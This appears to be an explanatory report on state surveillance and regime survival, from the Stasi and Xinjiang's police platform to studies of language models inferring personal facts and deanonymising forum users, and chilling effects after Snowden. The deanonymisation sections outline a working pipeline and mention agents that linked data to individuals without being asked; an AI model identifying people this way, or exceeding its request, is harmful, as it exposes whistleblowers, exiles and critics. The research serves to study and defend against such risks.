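Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist, analyses these marches in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994). In the threshold models, a bigger crowd makes it easier for the next person to join. Lohmann adds that people at home learn from the crowd how many others are unhappy. They learn little from seeing well-known dissidents, who would have marched anyway, but much more from seeing a dentist or a tram driver who has never protested before. Support for the government can collapse if more of these people turn out than expected, and the movement can fade if fewer do. Lohmann follows five cycles of demonstrations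 between 1989 and 1991, in which turnout fell as well as rose.

The Stasi was watching the wrong people to predict the Leipzig march of 9 October 1989. That June, it reported that about 2,500 people were active in opposition groups across East Germany. Even if all of them had gone to Leipzig, they would have made up less than 4 per cent of the crowd. The other marchers had mostly kept their opinions to themselves, and many may not have known they would march until they saw their neighbours doing it.

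Better information might not have saved the regime. The Stasi already kept a list of about 86,000 people to arrest, intern or watch closely in a crisis, but its leaders never carried out the plan. In Leipzig, thousands of police and soldiers stood ready on 9 October, but local officials couldn't get clear orders from Berlin and let the march go ahead. Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising in 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept his troops in their barracks. Hungary had also opened its border with Austria, so East Germans could leave without crossing the Wall.

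Other communist governments in Eastern Europe fell within months of East Germany's, although their secret police forces were smaller relative to their populations. This suggests that the loss of Soviet support mattered more than how closely each government watched its people. The Stasi may still have helped East Germany last about 40 years, nearly three times the median for an autocracy, and it may have broken up many opposition groups that nobody now remembers. But Soviet troops were there throughout, so it is hard to say how much surveillance helped.

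### North Korea

The same family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues call the country perhaps the most intense police state in power today, with one security employee or informant for every 40 people. The regime survived the collapse of its Soviet ally, a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and two changes of leader.

The North Korean regime's survival is a problem for Caplan's account of succession. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, so he had seen a rich, free country before he inherited power in 2011. He kept the system, and in 2013 he executed his uncle, one of the most powerful men in the country. An heir whose family's wealth and safety depend on the regime may have little reason to reform it, whatever he believes. Caplan's argument may apply better to parties that choose leaders from among many officials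 than to dynasties.

Surveillance is only one possible reason for North Korea's durability. The regime has its own army and doesn't rely on foreign troops to control its people. China sent soldiers to save it in 1950 and became its most important trading partner after the Soviet Union collapsed. North Korea can severely punish people for watching South Korean dramas, whereas most East Germans could watch West German television. Geddes and colleagues count five surviving regimes among the 16 communist states that existed in 1988, and none of the five depended on Soviet troops to stay in power.

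Comparing the numbers of watchers doesn't show whether surveillance keeps regimes in power either. Saddam Hussein had one watcher for every 5,090 Iraqis, by Kendall-Taylor and colleagues' figures, and ruled for 24 years until a foreign invasion removed him. Hissène Habré had one for every 10,000 people in Chad and fell to rebels after eight years. The two most heavily watched of the four countries had the longest-lasting regimes, but they were also the only two under communist rule, which may explain why their regimes lasted.

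North Korea's regime has outlasted its founder by more than 30 years, and its people have no obvious way to replace their rulers. This is evidence that a regime can deny people political choice for several generations in one country. But the country's roughly 26 million people are about 0.3 per cent of the world's population, so it doesn't meet the threshold for a global catastrophe.

### What history cannot test

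The historical record includes very few totalitarian regimes. Caplan relies mainly on three, and one of them fell in a world war. Three cases, or even ten, are too few to separate the effects of surveillance from those of ideology, wealth and foreign allies.

None of the regimes that have ended had an easy way to interpret everything it collected. A Stasi officer had to read a letter to know what was in it, and informants could lie, exaggerate or lose interest. The datasets described here stop between 2010 and 2017, before governments had large language models. Fortune (2026) reports that there are now 92 autocracies, many of them becoming more repressive. Some will use large language models, but it could take decades to see whether those regimes last longer as a result.

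Every modern regime has also had foreign rivals. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is perhaps the closest to an exception. Djuve and colleagues date that regime from 1615, when its founder defeated his last major opponents at Osaka. The shoguns restricted foreign contact, made regional lords leave their families in the capital as hostages, and organised households into small groups whose members answered for one another's conduct. They stayed in power for about 250 years with nothing more advanced than paper records. Their government fell in 1868, 15 years after an American fleet arrived.

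## Field data on AI surveillance in use

It is too early to tell whether AI surveillance makes regimes last longer, but researchers can see what police do in the months and years after they get it. Much of the quantitative evidence comes from China, where the Finance Ministry keeps a database of what local governments buy.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) ask in *AI-tocracy* whether autocracy and AI strengthen each other. Police might buy facial recognition to control unrest, and their money and data might help companies develop better products, which police might then buy too.

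To test this, the economists combined three sets of records. They found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 in a database built from news reports. They used nearly three million government contracts to identify which local police forces and other security agencies had bought facial recognition, and software registrations to identify what the 7,837 Chinese companies in that business had produced. One of the contracts, signed by a city police force in Heilongjiang province in August 2018, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

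Police bought more facial recognition after unrest in their prefecture, a unit of local government below the province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

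It is harder to find out whether the technology works. Police who expect trouble buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it causes protests. Beraja and colleagues avoid this problem by using the weather, which police can't control, to predict unrest. A thunderstorm might keep people at home, while a long spell of extreme weather might cause hardship that leads them to protest. The economists took 18 measurements from local weather stations and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that worked best. The weather predicted unrest mainly on days when people elsewhere in China were already protesting.

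This gave them a score for how favourable the weather was to unrest in each prefecture and quarter. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, favourable weather should produce less of it where police own more of the technology. Leaving out some small terms and the controls, the main estimate is

U = 0.92W − 0.23(W × A)

*U* is unrest, *W* is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and *A* is the amount of facial recognition that police had already bought. All three are in standard deviations from the average. If *W* is 1, unrest is 0.92 above average in a prefecture with an average amount of the technology, but only 0.69 above average where *A* is also 1. Facial recognition therefore cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, though the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from almost no reduction to about a half. Cameras without AI had no clear effect, but cameras and AI together cut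 the effect of the weather by more than half.

Well-run local governments might have both newer technology and less unrest. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked at facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks, and found that it made no clear difference to unrest. They also used the weather to retest whether unrest leads police to buy AI. The estimated effect was larger than before, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. However, the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was only 0.24.

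The formula describes how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not how much unrest there is. In average weather, *W* is zero and both terms disappear, and the full estimate links an extra standard deviation of facial recognition to only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest. That figure is not a fair test of the technology's effect, because police buy it where they expect trouble. So the best evidence in *AI-tocracy* concerns protests that depend on the weather, which may be the easiest to prevent.

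The study cannot show whether facial recognition helps the Chinese Communist Party stay in power, because the party ruled every prefecture throughout the period. Local unrest is also a poor measure of threats to the regime. Police might prevent many small demonstrations about unpaid wages and still miss the discontent that leads to a much larger one. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. In November 2022, after the study's data end, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, and some called on Xi Jinping to step down. Local police had been buying facial recognition for years by then, but the protests still spread, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

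### What police contracts do for AI companies

The other half of the loop depends on the companies. Beraja and colleagues studied companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Over the next two years, these companies produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. For example, a company that trains its software on police footage could use what it learns to build a system for shops.

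Companies might benefit from any government contract in a restless area, so the economists compared police contracts with those from other public bodies in similar areas. Police contracts led to about ten more products over two years. When the economists adjusted for company size and contract value, the gap fell to four and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that this adjustment goes too far, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a company. When they used the weather to identify restless areas, a gap of about four products remained statistically significant even after the adjustment.

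*AI-tocracy* found no sign that companies without police contracts suffered, but it looked only at facial recognition. Police demand could still have drawn engineers away from medical software or robotics. Repression may also make research worse in ways that a count of products would miss. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that China's chances of leading the world in AI depend on whether the benefit of extra data from surveillance outweighs the harm that censorship and control do to creativity. *AI-tocracy* shows that one industry can grow under an autocracy that buys its products, but not that autocracies will lead in AI generally.

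### More arrests and less welfare

Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts with a ruler who can't tell his committed opponents from people who are only mildly unhappy. He may spend money on everyone, for instance on schools, pensions and farming. This won't win over the committed opponents, but it may stop the others from joining them. Once surveillance lets him identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper, and he has less reason to keep everyone else content.

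Xu tests this with the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance system that China's police ministry began planning in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. A local official told Xu that if someone blacklisted for petitioning the government booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. A second phase added street cameras, and later facial recognition.

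Counties received the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in those that had it with changes in those that didn't. Suppose security spending rises from 100 to 130 yuan per person in counties with the system, and from 90 to 105 in the others. The system's estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 30 minus 15, or 15 yuan per person. This estimate is valid only if spending would have risen equally in both groups without the system.

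Xu used county budgets from 1994 to 2007 to study the first phase of Golden Shield, and records of 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017 to study the second. Counties with the system spent more on police and courts and detained more activists. They also spent less on welfare and provided fewer public goods. The central government paid for most of the system, and local security budgets exclude its cost, so the rise in security spending did not just reflect the cost of the equipment. Surveillance seems to have made arrests easier, so local governments made more of them.

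This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that governments look after people partly because they depend on them. A county leader who needs less goodwill can spend less on getting it. But the comparison has weaknesses. Xu treats the roughly 40 prefectures that received police ministry awards for their first-phase work as the ones that finished early, and their police may have been unusually capable or zealous to begin with. Xu tries to correct for this by controlling for earlier repression and matching similar counties. The detention records come from human rights organisations' lists, which inevitably miss people. The average county had about 1.5 recorded detentions in 12 years, while one had 256, so a few places could strongly influence the result.

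The first phase also used little that would now count as AI. Matching names against a blacklist needs no machine learning, so the welfare findings mostly concern the effect of linking records. More arrests do not prove that the opposition became weaker. Xu accepts that preventive arrests could teach people to hide their opinions, the problem Yang found in Chinese censorship data, but thinks governments can limit this by hiding most arrests from the public.

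### How the Xinjiang platform works

China has taken surveillance furthest in Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. In 2018, researchers obtained a copy of the phone app that connects officials to the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. Human Rights Watch published the results in 2019 in *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

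The platform first links details that officials enter, such as a person's height and the colour of their car, to the person's national identity number. It also tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitors people's use of electricity and petrol stations. Checkpoints add further information, and some have machines that copy identifying data from people's phones as they pass.

The platform can then flag people for behaviour it treats as abnormal, such as using a phone registered to somebody else, using more electricity than usual, or leaving their home area without permission. The app treats 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Officials can also report behaviour such as "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door".

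Finally, the platform sends someone to investigate. Suppose a tailor borrows his brother's phone for a month. The system detects that the phone's user is not its registered owner and assigns the case to a local officer. The officer visits the tailor, asks why he has the phone, searches it for banned material and enters the answers in the app. If the tailor has links abroad, the app can also prompt officers to investigate his relatives. Officials use lists of suspicious people to decide whom to detain, and those they detain have no right to a lawyer.

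The Chinese government says the purpose is to fight terrorism. Xinjiang has seen deadly attacks, including a bombing at a market in its capital in 2014, and the government claimed in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there in five years. It also says its systems target terrorists precisely, but Human Rights Watch says many, if not most, of the behaviours the platform looks for have no clear connection with terrorism. The number of arrests isn't enough to resolve this disagreement, because Chinese law defines terrorism so broadly. The number also doesn't show how many attacks the platform prevented.

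The authorities were holding up to a million people in political education camps, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible. That would be about one in 13 of the region's Turkic Muslims. If the government was willing to detain that many people, it had little need to weed out false alarms.

Such a system can also require a lot of human labour. In Xinjiang, officers had to visit homes, ask the questions, run the checkpoints and guard the camps. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, so it helped the government watch its own staff as well as the population. A regime like this still needs thousands of staff to obey, although it can find out sooner when they don't.

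The researchers had no password for the app and never connected to the platform's servers, so they could see what officials were told to look for, but not how many people the system flagged, how often it was wrong, or how many of those people ended up in a camp. It is also unclear how much of the work required AI. Recognising a face in a crowd does, but checking who owns a phone is a simple database search. The government also had complete military control of Xinjiang before it built the platform, so the region's subjugation provides little evidence about whether software could keep a weaker regime in power.

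### Selling surveillance abroad

Governments can buy these systems from abroad if they cannot build them. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals involving the Chinese companies in their data, using press reports and a list of sources covering 75 countries. That list also includes non-Chinese sellers, including an Israeli company that supplied Brazil's federal police with technology for use against drug traffickers and a German one that supplied security equipment to China.

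Repression in China seems to have helped Chinese companies start exporting. Companies whose first contract came from police in a prefecture with unrest were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than those whose first contract came from another public body in such a prefecture. But only about 1 per cent of the companies with these police contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021, so the result depends on very few companies. The export count also leaves out deals that neither side publicised.

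In a separate study of the trade, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. These purchases tended to coincide with a decline in the quality of the buyer's political institutions, but the technology didn't necessarily cause the decline. A president who already plans to weaken the courts might buy cameras as part of the same plan, and would probably have weakened the courts without them.

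AI surveillance may have different effects in different countries. An established dictator already has informants and obedient judges, so facial recognition may only make his police more efficient. An elected president who wants to stay in office may gain more, because he can find the opposition's organisers before he controls the courts or the press. But a weak democracy may still have journalists who can expose the purchase and voters who can remove the president. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare countries that bought the technology with similar countries that faced similar unrest but bought nothing, and follow both through several elections.

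Uganda shows how hard it is to judge from a single country whether surveillance keeps a government in power. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), summarising a news report by Stephen Kafeero, describes how the government used facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei against people who had taken part in protests. The government was also considering linking the system to the tax and immigration authorities. Local organisations called for a ban, with little or no effect. The cameras may help President Yoweri Museveni stay in power, but he had held office since 1986, so they can't explain his first 30 years.

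### Immigration, protest and policing in the United States

Accounts of surveillance in democracies often mix what agencies do with what their technology could do and what critics fear they will do next. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, begins with an imaginary crackdown on Americans protesting against immigration raids. In this scenario, federal agencies match anonymous accounts to commercial data they have bought, hundreds of AI characters run by the FBI join the protesters' private chat groups, and police know whom to arrest before anyone reaches the street.

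Ball says this has not happened. He argues that the technology exists and is already in widespread use, so only policy and budgets prevent it. He reached this view after talking to current and former police and intelligence staff and to people inside large AI companies. These sources are well placed to know what the tools can do, but their knowledge is not evidence that any agency has combined the tools in this way.

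US agencies already buy personal information from data brokers, which collect it from apps, shops and websites. A report declassified by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2023 confirmed that intelligence agencies do this and described the data as both useful and sensitive. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but an agency that buys similar records from a broker may not need one. Agencies can buy the records without AI, though AI makes them far easier to search.

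Some of the clearest recent examples come from US immigration enforcement. In early 2025, according to press reports, the government began using AI to review the social media accounts of foreign students and revoke the visas of those it considered supporters of Hamas. Critics called this a threat to free speech, because software that looks for support for a banned group may also flag people who only criticise a war. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement hired the software company Palantir to build ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help it choose whom to deport and keep track of who has left. The contract doesn't show how accurate the system is or how many deportations depended on it.

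Non-citizens are easier to target than voters because a government can cancel a visa without proving a crime. But targeting them can also affect citizens. If a foreign student leaves a group chat because she fears losing her visa, the American students in it lose a member and perhaps an organiser. The government may also keep the software after the campaign ends.

Local police also use cameras sold by Flock Safety, which read the number plates of passing cars and let police search the records, including those of other forces that share them. Police mainly present these cameras as a way to find stolen cars and wanted people. Ball cites a report by the news site 404 Media that officers used them to follow a man across state lines and create a pretext to search his car for cannabis. One case can't show how common such misuse is, but it shows that police can use a network meant for one purpose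 for another without new equipment.

The benefits of mass surveillance have not always been easy to find. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much data the National Security Agency was collecting, the agency had to justify its programme to Congress. Ball, who worked on the original reporting for the *Guardian*, writes that the only result it could show for billions of dollars was the detection of one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. He thinks the agency was collecting data faster than it could analyse it. AI may have removed that limit, so the old record is a poor guide to what the agency can do now, but it is still a reason to be cautious about claims that collecting everything will make people safer.

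### Intelligence agencies in Britain

British intelligence agencies reveal even less. In 2024, the heads of the CIA and of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said their agencies were using AI to summarise material, suggest ideas, find important information in large amounts of data and test whether their own operations would stay secret. Most of these uses could involve either information about foreign armies or the emails of British citizens.

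Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the London campaign group in November 2026, uses leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements to try to fill in the gaps. It concludes that agencies can probably use AI to judge people's feelings from what they write, map their relationships, predict their movements and choose intelligence targets. These are reasonable guesses about technology that companies already sell, but the main findings use the words "appear" and "likely" because they describe what agencies can probably do rather than what anyone has seen them do.

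In 2021, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would host data for Britain's intelligence agencies. In July 2025, the British government gave a national security investment fund another £330 million over four years for technology with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI. Neither the hosting arrangement nor the funding shows whose data the agencies analyse.

Privacy International makes a stronger case about the law, noting that when the British government does regulate AI, it still exempts intelligence agencies from many of the rules. The group's claim that the agencies use AI with few guardrails or consequences is harder to support, since some of their safeguards may also be secret. But people who can't find out about a system can't challenge it in court or vote against it. On Pettit's account of freedom, that would matter even if every official used the system properly.

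### Selection, secrecy and time

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six surveillance systems, including Flock's cameras, British facial recognition vans and the Xinjiang platform. They found many of the same weaknesses in democracies and autocracies, although they had expected large differences. These weaknesses included police access to data collected for other purposes, gaps in regulation, and staff who ignored the rules on human oversight. They also found that splitting a system among many companies and agencies doesn't necessarily make it safer, because each can blame the others when something goes wrong.

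Sania and colleagues chose systems they already regarded as examples of AI-enabled authoritarianism and that had enough public documentation in English to study. Their comparison can show how such systems go wrong, but not how often. Suppose 100 governments buy AI surveillance and ten of them later become much more repressive. A researcher who studies only those ten will find AI surveillance in every case. She would also need to study the other 90, and governments that bought none, to know whether the surveillance made any difference.

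Secrecy makes it hard to put together a fairer sample. It can skew the evidence in either direction, because an agency may hide abuses that would alarm the public or successes that would reassure it. Beraja and colleagues could study Chinese police because the government keeps records of its contracts, while Human Rights Watch needed a copy of a police app. A government that kept more secrets might look less repressive than one that published what it bought.

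Even perfect records would not yet cover enough time to show whether AI surveillance helps regimes survive. The data on unrest in *AI-tocracy* span seven years, half the median life of a modern autocracy. Suppose that AI surveillance cut a regime's annual risk of falling from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, and that researchers followed 40 autocracies that had it and 40 similar ones that didn't. After seven years, they would expect about five regimes to have fallen in the first group and ten in the second, but that gap could easily arise by chance. After 30 years, they would expect about 18 and 28, a gap much less likely to be due to chance.

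## Experiments on identifying people and on how watching changes behaviour

Outsiders can't tell how often the Xinjiang platform flags the wrong person. In an experiment, researchers already know the right answers, so they can count a system's mistakes. They can also measure how people's behaviour changes when they learn that someone may be watching.

### Guessing facts about a writer

A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, date of birth and sex together single out 87 per cent of Americans. Many people reveal facts like these without noticing, though few post all three online.

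Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested how well language models pick up such clues. The researchers read 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income. They then gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4, the best of them, matched the researchers' answers 85.5 per cent of the time with its first guess. It did best on sex, at 98 per cent, and worst on income, at 63 per cent. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where the manoeuvre is common.

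The researchers spent about 112 hours on their own reading. They estimate that a model works 240 times faster, which would cut the time to less than half an hour, at about a hundredth of the cost.

These scores measure agreement with a careful human reader. Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the answers were true, so if a teenager pretending to be a pensioner had fooled both the researchers and GPT-4, the model's wrong guess would have counted as correct. The researchers also left out answers they weren't fairly sure of, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

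Deleting the obvious clues gave only partial protection. When Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanks out places, names, dates and ages, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 per cent. Its accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the attributes that people had found easiest to infer, but by only 8 for the hardest. The tool could delete place names such as "Melbourne", but it could not remove every mention of a local habit or every local turn of phrase.

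### From facts to names

Some software goes beyond inferring that someone is, say, a nurse in Leeds and tries to work out her name. Researchers need two measures to judge how well it does this. Suppose it examines 1,000 anonymous accounts and names an owner only when it is confident. It names 500 people and is right about 450. Its *precision*, the share of its answers that are right, is 90 per cent. Its *recall*, the share of all the owners that it correctly names, is 45 per cent. If its users set it to be more cautious, it might name only 202 people and be right about 200. Precision would rise to 99 per cent, but recall would fall to 20 per cent.

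In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) first tested whether an AI agent that could search the web could identify people from their posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of what each user had posted. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67 per cent, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

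They then tested a method that compares accounts with a large, fixed pool of candidates. A model summarises what each account reveals, a search produces a shortlist, and a model picks the best match and rates how likely that match is to be right.

| Test | People to find | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
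| Match Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Match Reddit users' earlier and later comments, a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |

At 99 per cent precision, an older statistical method identified at most 0.2 per cent of people in any of these tests. The method is based on a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, and it needs neatly organised data, whereas language models can use ordinary conversation. Language models may also do better on the Netflix data itself. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents identified 79.2 per cent of people in the hardest version of the Netflix test, compared with 56.0 per cent for a classical method. In other tests, the agents sometimes linked data to individuals without being asked.

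The method did much worse on the film forums, where it could use only people's opinions of films. At 90 per cent precision, recall rose from 3 per cent for users who had mentioned one film in both places to 48 per cent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

### How far the results reach

Larger pools make the task harder, though not as quickly as one might expect. For the LinkedIn test, Lermen and colleagues fit the formula

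R = 98.35 − 8.88 log<sub>10</sub>(N)

*R* is recall at 90 per cent precision, as a percentage, and *N* is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase in the pool lowers recall by about 9 percentage points. With a million candidates, recall would be about 45 per cent, and with 100 million about 27 per cent. But the largest pool tested had 89,000 people, so the last figure is an extrapolation to a pool more than a thousand times larger.

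The tests in the table also assume that the right person is always somewhere in the pool. A police force with an anonymous account and a list of suspects may have the wrong list. Lermen and colleagues show what this does to precision:

Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is in the pool, and *T* is recall. *M* is how often the software picks the wrong person when the owner is in the pool, and *F* is how often it picks anyone when the owner isn't. As π falls, *F* matters more, which is the base-rate problem again.

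Lermen and colleagues estimate that a simpler version of their method would still find about 9 per cent of owners at 90 per cent precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is surprisingly good but probably unreliable, because it requires *F* to be no more than about one in a million and they had only 5,000 accounts without a match to test. Even if the method made no false matches on those accounts, *F* could still be as high as about one in 1,700, and precision as low as 1.5 per cent. They acknowledge that the estimate is very uncertain when matches are this rare.

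People who link their accounts to LinkedIn aren't trying very hard to stay anonymous, either. A whistleblower might open a new account, post twice and never mention her job. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for people like her, but they expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar.

Their closest test of people who had been promised some privacy used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of the names correct but couldn't confirm them. They also cite a 2024 study by Nyffenegger and colleagues, which found that even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

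### Hiding from a model that reads everything

Writers can also use language models to defend themselves. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which one model tries to guess facts about the writer and another rewrites the text to remove the clues. *Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* (2025) describes this as effective but slow, because the models have to repeat the process for each text. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) combines more selective rewriting with small changes designed to make the attacker's model refuse to answer.

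Refusals may stop an amateur using a commercial chatbot, but a government can run a model that never refuses. When Staab and colleagues tested commercial models in 2023, no company's models refused more than about 11 per cent of their requests. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably detect deanonymisation, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

A defence that hides one fact about a person may also fail to hide who they are. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) studies people who send questions to a chatbot through an intermediary that conceals their names. Rewriting the questions made it harder to group them by writer, but did not meaningfully change how often an attacker could identify the right author. Rewriting tools also cannot change posts that other people copied years ago.

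These results don't show what a state could do with the technique. Searching for the owners of ten million accounts at $1 to $4 each would cost $10 million to $40 million, which many governments could afford. If the agent matched its Hacker News results, it would identify 6.7 million people correctly and about 740,000 wrongly. It would probably identify far fewer, because most anonymous accounts are harder to identify than those. The government would also need the posts, and platforms can restrict bulk downloads.

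A government that can order a platform to hand over users' phone numbers has less need to guess who they are from what they write. The technique may therefore be most useful to those without that power, such as a foreign government looking for exiles, a company looking for a critic among its staff, or a stalker.

### Reading and searching after Snowden

American courts have often doubted that surveillance changes the behaviour of people who are not themselves watched. In 2013, the Supreme Court called such fears "too speculative" when it dismissed a challenge to surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). The effect is hard to measure because nobody can directly count the articles people would have read if they had felt unobserved. Edward Snowden's disclosures that June gave researchers a way to estimate the number, because surveillance that had existed for years suddenly became front-page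 news.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google data on the popularity of 282 search terms in eleven countries. Independent raters had judged how sensitive each term was, including whether searching for it might get someone into trouble with the government. Searches for the most sensitive terms fell after the 2013 Snowden disclosures, but estimates of the drop vary. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, gives 5 per cent for US searches such as "dirty bomb", while one version of the paper gives about 10 per cent for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government.

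*Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, objected to tweets claiming that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. It described the change, in the version it discussed, as small and limited to the United States. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, searches returned to normal after a few months. The data also can't show who changed their behaviour. If 1,000 daily searches become 950, fifty people may have stopped completely, or hundreds may have become slightly more careful.

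Wikipedia publishes actual page views, which provide clearer evidence. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tracked views of 48 articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles had more than 81 million views in that time. Penney compared the level and trend of views before and after June 2013. He also asked 415 people recruited online to rate how likely the topics were to raise privacy concerns.

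Views fell sharply and the trend changed from growth to decline, which Penney interprets as a possible lasting chill. The Intercept (2016) puts the immediate drop at 20 per cent, while *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by Citizen Lab, the Canadian research group where Penney was a fellow, puts it at nearly 30 per cent. The two reports may be comparing different months. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* gives monthly views of 3.0 million just before the disclosures and 2.2 million within two months, a fall of 27 per cent.

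But the lowest monthly figure before the disclosures was also 2.2 million, so Penney's drop begins at a peak. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have contributed to that peak by making people curious about terrorism, and some of the later fall may reflect fading curiosity. Citizen Lab reports a larger drop for the topics that raters considered most sensitive, which fits a chilling effect better than a general loss of interest. Even so, the disclosures came at the same time for every article in the study, and no similar group of readers remained unaware of them.

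Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* found much less change. It followed American web users from May 2013 to January 2014, measuring their searches on Microsoft's Bing, visits to pages about privacy and use of anonymity tools. The birth of Prince George in July 2013 drew far more searches than the surveillance programme. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23 per cent but were back to normal by the second week. Tor, a network that conceals who is visiting a website, gained at most 15,000 American users.

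These results are consistent with Penney's, because the two studies measured different behaviour. Avoiding an article about car bombs is easier than learning to use Tor, so some people may have done only the first, and they would show up in Penney's figures but not in Preibusch's. Surveys suggest that only a minority made either kind of change. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 25 per cent of Americans who knew about the programmes said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat", and 17 per cent said this about search engines.

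### Speaking up when the government may be listening

People who argue in public also risk disagreement. In what researchers call a *spiral of silence*, people who think they are in a minority keep quiet, which makes their side look even smaller. Another survey by the Pew Research Center found that people who thought their colleagues agreed with them about Snowden were about three times more likely to say they would join a conversation about him at work.

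Elizabeth Stoycheff tested whether surveillance makes this worse in *Under Surveillance* (2016). She showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against Islamic State and reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity. The participants then said how likely they were to comment on, like or share the post, or write something similar, and whether they thought most people agreed with them.

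The reminder didn't affect everyone the same way. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, people who supported or tolerated surveillance, who made up most of the sample, became less willing to speak when they felt outnumbered and more willing when they felt they were in the majority. The reminder seems to have made these people more inclined to follow the crowd, though one might have expected critics of surveillance to be the most frightened.

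Kuran's theory of hidden opinions depends on this kind of behaviour. But 255 people is a small sample for an effect that appears only in some of them. The participants were also predicting how they would respond to an invented post on one subject, and people may be braver or more timid when their real friends can see what they write.

### Confiding in chatbots

In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, a third of users said they had told a chatbot something they kept from other people. DuckDuckGo sells itself on privacy, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Tran, Lu and colleagues, found that the behaviour of 300 American ChatGPT users didn't match their stated concern about privacy.

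IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies can keep conversations for up to three years after the user deletes them if staff have reviewed them. Many users may not realise this. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, the lawyer Christakis (2026) argues that uncertainty about confidentiality makes some people censor themselves and others reveal too much. Both reactions are plausible, but he offers no experiment showing how common either is.

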